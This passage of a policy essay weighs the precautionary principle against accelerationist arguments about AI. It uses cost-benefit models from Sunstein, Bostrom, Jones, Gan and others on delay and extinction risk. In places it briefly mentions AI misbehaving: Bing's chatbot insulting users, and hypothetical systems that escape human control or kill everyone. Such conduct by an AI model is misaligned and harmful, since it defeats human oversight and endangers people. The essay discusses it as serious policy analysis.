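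It would also need a way for each side to verify the other's compliance, which exists for nuclear material but not yet for AI. More than 1,300 employees of Western AI developers, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, have signed a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories work for companies competing to develop AI, and they evidently think that its development could be slowed.

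## The case against precaution

Even people who think governments can slow AI may doubt that governments should do so over harms nobody has seen yet. Safety advocates often appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that a serious possible harm justifies restriction before it has been proved. Andreessen lists this principle among his enemies and writes that it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, find that his manifesto treats precautionary regulation as ideological or irrational. Other writers make the serious arguments behind his claim more carefully.

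### A weak principle and a strong one

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) sets out the weak form of the principle, which holds that where damage may be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. Under this form, an AI developer could not defeat a testing rule by pointing out that nobody has proved that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could still defeat the rule by showing that the tests cost too much for what they find.

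The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Under this rule, an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and perhaps before training it.

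The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that how much the principle demands depends on what the developer has to show. A developer can pass a fixed set of tests for knowledge of weapons, but it cannot prove that no user will ever do serious harm with its model, just as a maker of kitchen knives could not prove this about its knives. Some advocates of the principle ask for something close to such proof. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told Congress that risky activities should stop until science shows that the damage will not occur.

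### Risks on every side

Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because restrictions create risks too. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an activity, it is also enough to forbid regulating it.

His example of arsenic in drinking water shows how this happens. In 2001 the United States government was considering whether to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives a year. But the spending may itself lead to deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to die younger. One estimate is that every $7.25 million spent leads to one death, which would mean about 28 deaths a year from the new limit. The net effect might then be anywhere from 84 lives saved a year to 23 lost. Higher costs might also close some local water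 systems, and people would dig private wells with even more arsenic.

Sunstein does not vouch for the $7.25 million figure, and economists dispute whether the effect exists. His argument doesn't depend on it, because the strong principle requires only a plausible possibility of harm. Other precautions also carry risks. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep them from getting good ones, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

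Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people look at only one of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, and they fear new hazards more than familiar ones. A patient harmed by a faulty AI diagnostic system can sue, but one who dies because regulators hadn't approved a good system may never know it would have saved them. Accelerationists emphasize these deaths from delay.

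Critics of precaution can make the same mistake in the other direction. When Andreessen calls the deaths he expects from slower AI "a form of murder", he treats a possible harm from regulation as decisive and leaves regulators to prove otherwise. This applies the Wingspread principle to governments, and it gives no guidance on which course to take, since releasing AI quickly may also cause deaths.

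Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. He says that people invented the precautionary principle to stop it, and calls the failure to build it "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". President Nixon had wanted 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the United States never had many more than 110. Andreessen's history is doubtful, however. Sunstein traces the principle to German environmental policy in the mid-1970s and dates its first international recognition to 1982. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, largely because demand for electricity had slowed and borrowing had become expensive.

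Germany would have been a better example. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the government decided to close all its reactors, and the country kept burning coal. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. This is the kind of substitute risk that Sunstein describes.

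The Australian economist John Quiggin (2023) replies to Andreessen that new reactors have barely kept pace with closures, while solar power has grown from almost nothing to about 400 gigawatts of new capacity a year. That is nearly the capacity of all the world's nuclear plants combined. The comparison overstates solar's output, because a gigawatt of panels produces perhaps a fifth as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of reactors. Solar also came too late to replace the coal that countries burned in the 1980s. But Quiggin is right that the loss was less permanent than Andreessen suggests.

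The German case is only partly relevant to AI. When Germany chose to close its reactors, people had run nuclear plants for half a century and could compare their record with that of coal. The lesson of nuclear power is to compare the risks of acting with the risks of not acting, but frontier models are too new to have the record that one side of this comparison requires.

### A default in favour of the new

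Max More, a philosopher of the transhumanist movement (which favours using technology to enhance human beings), proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a replacement for precaution. The principle is that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, and that anyone who proposes a restriction should account for the harm it would do, including lost opportunities. He would consider restrictions only where a harm is severe and reasonably probable, and would deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.

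Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. The title refers to his rule that new technology is allowed by default and people deal with harms as they appear. Under this rule, anyone who wants to stop an invention has to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Thierer argues that if a society bases policy on worst-case scenarios, it will never see the best outcomes.

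Thierer's favourite example is the internet. In the 1990s, nobody needed a licence to open a website in the United States, and American companies came to lead the industry. This is good evidence for not requiring licences, at least for technologies whose failures are mostly small. It is less clear evidence for his full view, which relies on courts to deal with harms afterwards, because a 1996 law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted.

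Neither principle is as far from the Rio Declaration as its supporters suggest. More wants restrictions proportionate to the risk, Rio calls for cost-effective ones, and both would allow a cheap test for a likely and serious danger. The two principles conflict with the strong form of precaution when the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, the Wingspread rule would block its release and Thierer's would allow it. The dispute is about how to act without knowing the risk, so it matters who lacks that knowledge and whether mistakes can be undone.

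### What rule-makers cannot know

When discussing ignorance, accelerationists draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek described what happens when tin becomes scarce, whether because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for it. Most people who buy tin don't know the reason and don't need to. The price rises, and each of them saves tin in whatever way suits their own business. A central planner would have to collect the details of how each business could save tin, many of which nobody has written down.

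Andreessen states a blunter version, in which the people close to the buyer have all the real information and the centre "knows nothing". The argument is strong for AI. No official in 2022 could have listed what people would do with ChatGPT. Users found many of these uses by trying things, and a regulator who had to approve each use in advance would have approved only the ones it had thought of.

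Hayek, however, was arguing against planning an economy, a much larger task than setting safety rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he accepted that governments could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use without harming competition. He also saw that prices do not reflect damage to outsiders, such as the smoke from a factory. A shortage of tin raises its price because buyers have to pay for it, but the price of a chatbot subscription does not reflect the risk to people who never bought one. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, Winter and Bullock make this point about national security and large-scale social disruption, which they think markets handle poorly.

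Knowledge about frontier models is also less dispersed than knowledge about tin. The models' uses are dispersed, but a handful of companies hold most of the evidence about what an unreleased model can do, and a regulator could learn a good deal by asking them.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord make a more technical version of this argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that officials use simple models that follow a rule's effects only one or two steps ahead. Officials see only part of the system, and the information they receive loses accuracy as it passes up the hierarchy. Even total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to fit what they saw into models a human can understand. If the people at the top are corrupt, the damage spreads to everything they control.

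Regulators do make such errors. But if society is too complex to predict, nobody can predict that leaving it alone will turn out well. Releasing a powerful model is also a change, and in a chaotic system even a small change can have enormous effects. The worry about corruption at the top applies equally to a market where a few companies supply the strongest models. The argument supports having rules that officials can revise quickly better than it supports having no rules.

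The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. American companies, for example, began selling leaded petrol in 1923. By the time researchers had good evidence in the 1970s that ordinary exposure harmed children, refineries and car engines depended on it. The United States did not finish removing it from ordinary cars until 1996.

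Accelerationists can cite the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, since early rules are guesses. The second half counts against their policy of waiting for harms to appear. Winter and Bullock stress this second half, warning that if governments build up their abilities only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Collingridge himself advised choosing technologies and policies that remain easy to correct.

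### When trial and error works

Trial and error has worked well for most technologies, but it works only when people can survive the errors, notice them and trace them to their causes.

The painkiller Vioxx came close to failing on the last two. American regulators approved it in 1999, and millions of people took it. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common, so doctors could not tell whether the drug had caused a particular patient's. Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew it in September 2004, only after a trial comparing it with a placebo made the link clear enough to act on. Many people had died by then, but the harm to new patients stopped once pharmacies stopped selling it.

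A developer might publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and learn a year later that the model gives real help in making a dangerous virus. The developer could publish a safer version, but anyone who had downloaded the old one could keep it. Meta lost control of its LLaMA model in 2023, when somebody publicly posted the weights about a week after the company offered them to approved researchers. Harm would also be difficult to trace, because a model running on a private computer may leave no record with its developer.

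Simple arithmetic shows how much the possibility of recall matters. Suppose a product brings benefits worth 10 a year for five years, but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that does harm worth 60 a year. If recall is possible, the flaw comes to light after one year and the maker withdraws the product. Alternatively, the maker can test the product for a year first, which loses a year of benefits but finds any flaw.

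| Choice | If sound (90%) | If flawed (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, recall possible | 50 | −50 | 40 |
| Release now, no recall | 50 | −250 | 20 |
| Test for a year, then release if sound | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, release with no recall | 40 | −200 | 16 |

Releasing a product like Vioxx now (40) is better than testing it for another year (36). For published weights, testing (36) is much better than releasing now (20), even though the flaw is equally likely and does as much harm each year. With these numbers, a year of tests is worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw is above about 17 per cent for the recallable product, or about 4 per cent for the weights.

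Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, keeps a version of it for harms that are very large or permanent. In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he argued that governments should sometimes pay extra to avoid a step they cannot take back. He relied on what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The same article defends special precautions against catastrophic risks.

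The last row of the table shows the accelerationists' best reply, that waiting is worse than releasing at once if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The New Atlantis reports e/acc's view that "we will only learn by doing", and some of the evidence supports it. When Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, users found within days that it sometimes insulted them, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft traced much of the trouble to very long conversations and limited their length.

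But Microsoft ran that chatbot on its own computers and could change it overnight. The episode supports releasing a model in a form the developer can withdraw, as in the first row of the table. A developer can offer a model through its own servers for a year, learn from what users do, and publish the weights later if nothing serious turns up. Holding back the weights has drawbacks, since outside researchers can study published weights more closely and many users don't want to depend on one company. These drawbacks are still much smaller than those of keeping the model from everyone.

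Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worked in the White House in 2025, said in a debate hosted by Shapira that he did not think the main American companies would release a model that seemed likely to threaten anything like the overthrow of the government. He may be right about their intentions, but his view assumes that the companies can recognise such a model before release. If they can, then tests before release work for the most dangerous cases, and it is not true that people learn only by doing.

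### Catastrophes without probabilities

The table began with a one-in-ten chance, but people do not agree on a probability for the worst outcomes of AI. Economists distinguish risk, where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, where they cannot. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921.

One rule for such cases, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A either pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems the sensible choice. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies maximin to AI and concludes that governments should not wait for precise figures before acting.

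Accelerationists reply that speculative catastrophes can justify any policy. If probability doesn't matter, the worst disaster anyone can imagine decides what to do. But people can also imagine disasters caused by delay, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, then has the same problem that Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle, which rules out both action and inaction because both carry risks.

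Past uses of the rule support the reply. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it, and the philosopher Jon Elster used it against nuclear power in the 1980s. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein says that both examples now look badly out of date. He adds that maximin makes most sense when people have little to gain from taking the chance, and that avoiding every worst case from AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains.

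Gardiner answers that only realistic threats should count. That is a sensible limit, but people then have to agree on what is realistic. Tokson says that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. This is a little too strong. In the largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent gave such an answer, depending on how the question was worded. Even so, a danger that so many specialists take seriously is not just a regulator's invention.

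Tokson also suggests estimating the risk by multiplying the chances that developers build superintelligence, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that people then die out. Chances of 80, 50 and 50 per cent give a risk of 20 per cent, while chances of 50, 10 and 10 per cent give half of one per cent. Informed people hold views like both of these. The method shows where they disagree, but it doesn't establish which figure a government should use. How far the exception for catastrophe applies to AI therefore depends on what people expect AI to become.

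Even a 0.5 per cent chance of human extinction would be very high, and few governments would accept it from a chemical plant. An accelerationist who wants to dismiss the risk has to argue that it is far smaller than that, not just that it is uncertain.

### Four kinds of rule

Regulation includes many different tools, though people on both sides often speak of it as one thing. Sunstein notes that every tool a government might use, from labels to prohibitions, has its own precautionary principle. The main tools for AI require different amounts of knowledge in advance.

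| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | What officials must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Get permission before training or releasing a model | Which tests separate safe models from dangerous ones |
| Disclosure duty | Report test results, abilities and accidents | Which facts to ask for |
| Liability | Pay for harm after it happens | Very little, though a court must later trace the harm |
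| Ban | Refrain from building or releasing something | That no permitted version would be worth the risk |

The case against precaution is strongest against requiring approval before release. Officials have to define "safe" before anyone has much experience with the technology, and the process delays every useful model along with the dangerous ones. The physicist Max Tegmark nevertheless wants something like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, for AI. The objections seem to outweigh the benefits for a chatbot that its maker can withdraw. The case for approval is much stronger for the most capable models whose weights a developer plans to publish, because nobody can correct a mistake after publication.

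*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes regulating particular applications of language models instead of setting general rules for the technology. This reduces what officials need to learn, since medical regulators, for example, already understand medicine. But it would do little about somebody who uses a general model to plan an attack, because that person would not seek a regulator's approval.

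Hayek's argument hardly touches disclosure duties, and to some extent it favours them, since they bring out knowledge that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. They also make errors visible, which trial and error requires. The details decide whether they work. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* praises the European Union's duty to report serious incidents as a guard against dangers that regulators know nothing about. It then points out that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, which it treats as distinct from the general-purpose models underneath them. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.)

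Liability suits the accelerationist case best because developers don't have to ask permission and can choose their own precautions, and they know their products better than any official does. Thierer prefers remedies of this kind. But liability fails when nobody can trace the harm, or when the harm is human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue. It also weakens when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest.

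A ban stops trial and error altogether, so it needs the strongest justification. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* explains that the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, wants a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. This is close to the Wingspread rule, with the burden of proof on the builders. Most objections to precaution apply to it, including that it would postpone benefits. Its defenders need to show that an error with superintelligence could kill everyone, and that regulators could not rely on a narrower rule to prevent such an error.

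## The human cost of delay

Tests and pauses take time, and about 170,000 people die every day. Accelerationists argue that advanced AI could save many of them, so anyone who delays it shares the blame for their deaths. The argument needs three premises:

1. Advanced AI will prevent many deaths and lift many people out of poverty.
2. Regulation will make it arrive later.
3. The delay will not prevent a greater harm.

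If all three premises are true, regulation leads to deaths. Andreessen asserts the first two in his manifesto. He calls deaths that faster AI would have prevented "a form of murder", a phrase 404 Media quoted in the title of *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. The first two premises alone show only that delay does harm, which few safety advocates deny. By the same reasoning, the word "murder" would also apply to an investor who backs a video game with money that could have bought malaria nets, and nobody calls that murder.

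Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, makes a more careful case, which depends on how long a delay would last and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. He accepts that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He also thinks that the risk is very low and that waiting would hardly reduce it, which is the argument's third premise.

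### A break-even calculation

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would end all death, each year of delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent only 1 per cent of deaths, roughly malaria's share, a year's delay would mean 600,000 preventable deaths, and the threshold would be about 0.007 points.

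The table gives the reduction in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would justify a delay.

| Length of delay | AI would prevent all deaths | AI would prevent 10% | AI would prevent 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| One year | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Ten years | 7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

Barnett's example, a ten-year delay in exchange for a one-point reduction in risk, is in the bottom row. He is right to reject the delay if AI would end death, but wrong if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, since the threshold is about 14 per cent. He says that nearly a billion people would die during the ten years, but at present rates about 600 million would, and the delay would cause only the deaths that AI would have prevented.

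The table also counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a modest medical advance might give each of them another ten years. Extinction would take about forty years from the average person. Counting years of life would therefore divide the figures in the last column by about four. It would not change the first column, because someone AI had cured of ageing would have as long to live as anybody else.

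### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future births, which now number about 130 million a year. If that rate held for only 500 years, extinction now would prevent 65 billion births, and the threshold for a year's delay would fall from 0.7 points to about 0.08, even if AI ended death.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning much further. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

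Despite this apparently overwhelming case for haste, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed for anyone who gives future lives the same weight as present ones. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause would last for years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, ten million years is 1 per cent of it, so reducing the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

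Barnett has two main objections. One is that AI systems that killed everyone would still exist and might build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid could leave a dead planet. The loss would then be the 8 billion people alive today, which is terrible but not astronomical. This objection depends on the AI civilisation being as valuable as the one people would have built, and in particular on the AI systems being conscious. Barnett thinks they would be, but nobody knows how to check, and even a 1 per cent chance that he is wrong leaves an enormous expected loss.

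Barnett also objects that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that people rightly ignore predictions that distant when they debate housing or war. That is true of most policies, but the main long-term effect of extinction is easy to predict, because there would be no people. It is much harder to know whether a year's delay would lower the risk permanently or only postpone it, and Barnett is right to ask supporters of delay for evidence that it would lower the risk.

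### Risky surgery

Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed becomes more important on a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight to people who exist or will exist anyway, and does not count it as a loss if other people are never born. Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares building superintelligence to an operation that may kill the patient, who has a disease that will be fatal without it.

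In his simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the cut-off is 33 per cent.

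These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it, which is not the choice that most regulation presents. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. His answer is:

best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 9.4 years when it starts at 50 per cent.

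In both cases, people should go ahead when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, and about 2 per cent of people would die during that year.

But 2 per cent is too high. Bostrom gets his death rate by dividing 1 by the 40 years that people have left, which gives 2.5 per cent a year. The true rate is about 0.7 per cent, because most people alive today will die several decades from now. With that rate, his formula gives a wait of more than eleven years instead of eight months, or about ten years after allowing for today's population getting older. People should then go ahead at a risk of 6 or 7 per cent. The person-affecting view still favours building superintelligence over never building it, but it supports a much longer wait than Bostrom suggests.

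In the case with a 20 per cent risk, Bostrom finds that valuing each future year 3 per cent less than the year before lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero. The best wait is shorter for the old and the ill than for the young and healthy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, nevertheless rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

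Bostrom's advice is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. An accelerationist could accept the first part, but someone would have to enforce the pause when commercial and military pressure to go ahead is greatest. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that the paper leaves out the impersonal view, on which future generations count, and that an overall judgement would have to include other factors.

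### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction

Longer life is only one of the benefits that accelerationists expect. The other is wealth, and the economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk it can justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year, consumption per person grows at a rate g, but there is a chance δ that everyone dies. The society should stop when

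v(c) = g ÷ δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10, so the society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With a yearly risk of 2 per cent, it is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the society should never start. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up". Nobody knows the real risk, and a difference of one percentage point can decide whether the society should run the AI at all.

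How long v takes to reach 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Then v rises so slowly that the society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three.

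If γ is 2, a year's well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 now and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than an average American's is now, which is too little to justify a large chance of death. The society should therefore stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk is 4 per cent.

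Jones then considers a single gamble, in which all the risk comes when the society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra money does, and dying of cancer is as bad for a person as dying in an AI catastrophe. Jones regards a γ of 1 or less as unappealing, because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. How much people lose by delaying AI therefore depends mostly on how much it would improve medicine.

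Poverty is a partial exception, because extra money is worth much more to someone who has very little. Jones notes that poor people would accept larger gambles than rich ones. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Faster growth would help them if it reached them, but the world already produces more than $35 per person per day, so low total output is not the only obstacle.

Like Bostrom's simplest calculation, Jones's cut-offs compare using AI with never using it, so they do not show that using it this year is better than using it next year. Jones himself says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. In his model, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would disagree, because humanity would still have a future if a tenth of the population died.

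### Whether going faster can be safer

Jones assumes that faster progress brings more danger, but in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that it often brings less. They add up each year's chance of catastrophe over the whole future. If the total is X, civilisation survives with probability e^(−X).

Suppose that the world is in a dangerous stage of technology, with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and needs 50 years of progress to leave it. The chance of survival is 95.1 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 97.5 per cent. If progress stops partway through, the risk continues every year until a catastrophe happens.

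As people get richer, they will also give up more consumption for safety, so existential risk may rise at first and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution, which in some countries rose and then fell as incomes grew. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In their illustration, a sudden leap of ten years' progress raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 per cent to 65.7 per cent.

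All this applies to "state risk", the danger of having a technology. The result can be different for "transition risk", the danger of developing a new one. If doubling the speed of development doubles the yearly risk, people face twice the danger for half the time, and the total risk stays the same. If haste makes developers careless and the yearly risk triples, the total rises by half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

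*AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, applies their result to AI by comparing progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs. Someone who climbs ten rungs in five years spends less time in danger than someone who takes twenty years. That is true if the danger is that a rung will break while someone is standing on it. But if the danger is in stepping from one rung to the next, climbing faster doesn't help, because the climber takes as many steps and is more likely to slip. Much of the worry about frontier AI is about the steps, because each new model may have abilities nobody has seen before.

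The result also holds only if all technology, including defences, speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on their own timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. A policy that speeds up AI alone could have this effect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests directing research towards safer goals for several years, without slowing science as a whole.

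The model does not support Andreessen's opposition to regulation either, and its authors name him in saying so. Wealth makes the world safer in their model partly because "it hastens the day when regulation is severe". A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), finds that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping technology altogether, but a rate well above zero could still be slower than the current pace of AI development.

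### What holds medicine back

The benefits assumed in the formal models depend on how medicine works. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Nearly all of that time was spent on testing and manufacturing, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved about two days.

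Other diseases have treatments that fail to reach many patients. Doctors have been able to cure most tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet it killed about 1.25 million people in 2023. Most of them needed a diagnosis and a course of cheap antibiotics. AI may help with diagnosis, but clinics will still need funding.

Delaying AI can do harm even when drug trials are slow. If every new drug takes ten years to test, AI that arrives a year late still produces its cures a year late. The delay does little harm only when AI already proposes more promising drugs than hospitals can test, because another year of better proposals would then just make the queue longer.

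AI could also improve the drugs that enter human trials, about nine in ten of which fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. This may be the best reason to expect large medical benefits from AI without any change in how hospitals and regulators work.

Barnett does not expect medical AI alone to cure cancer or reverse ageing. He points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He therefore puts his hopes in general-purpose AI agents that can do most kinds of work, including building those industries. Bostrom, who expects superintelligence to cure all diseases eventually, also doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments would still need clinical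 trials and time to reach patients around the world.

So the first column of the break-even table, in which AI ends all death, describes a world with superintelligence and the means to deliver its cures. It is a poor estimate of what next year's model would do. For that model, a 1 per cent reduction in deaths is probably a generous estimate, since it would mean saving as many people as malaria kills.

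### Which rules delay anything

A law that requires a developer to publish its test results may not delay a model at all. A month of testing before release does delay it, but the threshold for a one-month delay in the break-even table is 0.06 points, even if AI would end all death. The developer can also continue its research during that month, so later models may not be delayed.

Rules can also exempt most medical AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is already useful in drug research. Training it took a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model needs, so a law that covers only the largest training runs would not apply to it. Barnett replies that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general-purpose agents, and that what makes those agents useful also makes them dangerous. If he is right, a rule aimed at the most dangerous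 systems will also delay the ones that would most improve people's health.

Rules can also cause delay without improving safety. Bostrom warns of regulation that slows useful applications and burdens companies with paperwork but doesn't reduce the serious risks. A hospital that needs separate approval for every minor update to a diagnostic system might keep using a worse version for months. The preventable-deaths argument is strongest against rules like this, because they add little safety to offset the deaths caused by delay.

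### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Barnett thinks delay adds very little safety. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. AI models have likewise become better at following instructions and keeping to their safety guidelines as companies have released them. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and they might not survive an AI system that escaped human control.

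The most important quantity is how much risk a month of safety research removes, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without arriving more than a year late. Its estimates, taken from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, imply that safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task would take about 17 months.

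That would fit within the 30 months available, which consist of 18 months to develop the AI at full speed and the one-year grace period. But if safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the estimates imply, it would be impossible to keep both promises under any policy.

Gan proposes that the developer do safety research first and then follow its original development schedule. Computing power keeps growing during the wait, so the same schedule later takes a smaller share of it, leaving more for safety research. In one version, this reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent.

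The 75 per cent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and many researchers would put it far lower. But a year's delay would be justified if it cut extinction risk by only 0.7 percentage points, even if AI would end all death. A plan like Gan's would meet that threshold with a fiftieth of the reduction in his example, provided that the catastrophe in question, a permanent loss of human control, would kill everyone.

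A delay can also increase risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered viruses, so waiting makes sense only if AI is a large enough part of the total risk. Bostrom adds that a pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, which would make the next jump in AI abilities larger and more sudden.

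What developers do during a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. The AI Futures Project lists, as one option, a pause in which developers stop improving their models and use all their computing power to serve customers. In Gan's model, nobody does safety research during such a pause, and the AI models already in use still pose a risk every month.

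## The claim that regulation protects large companies

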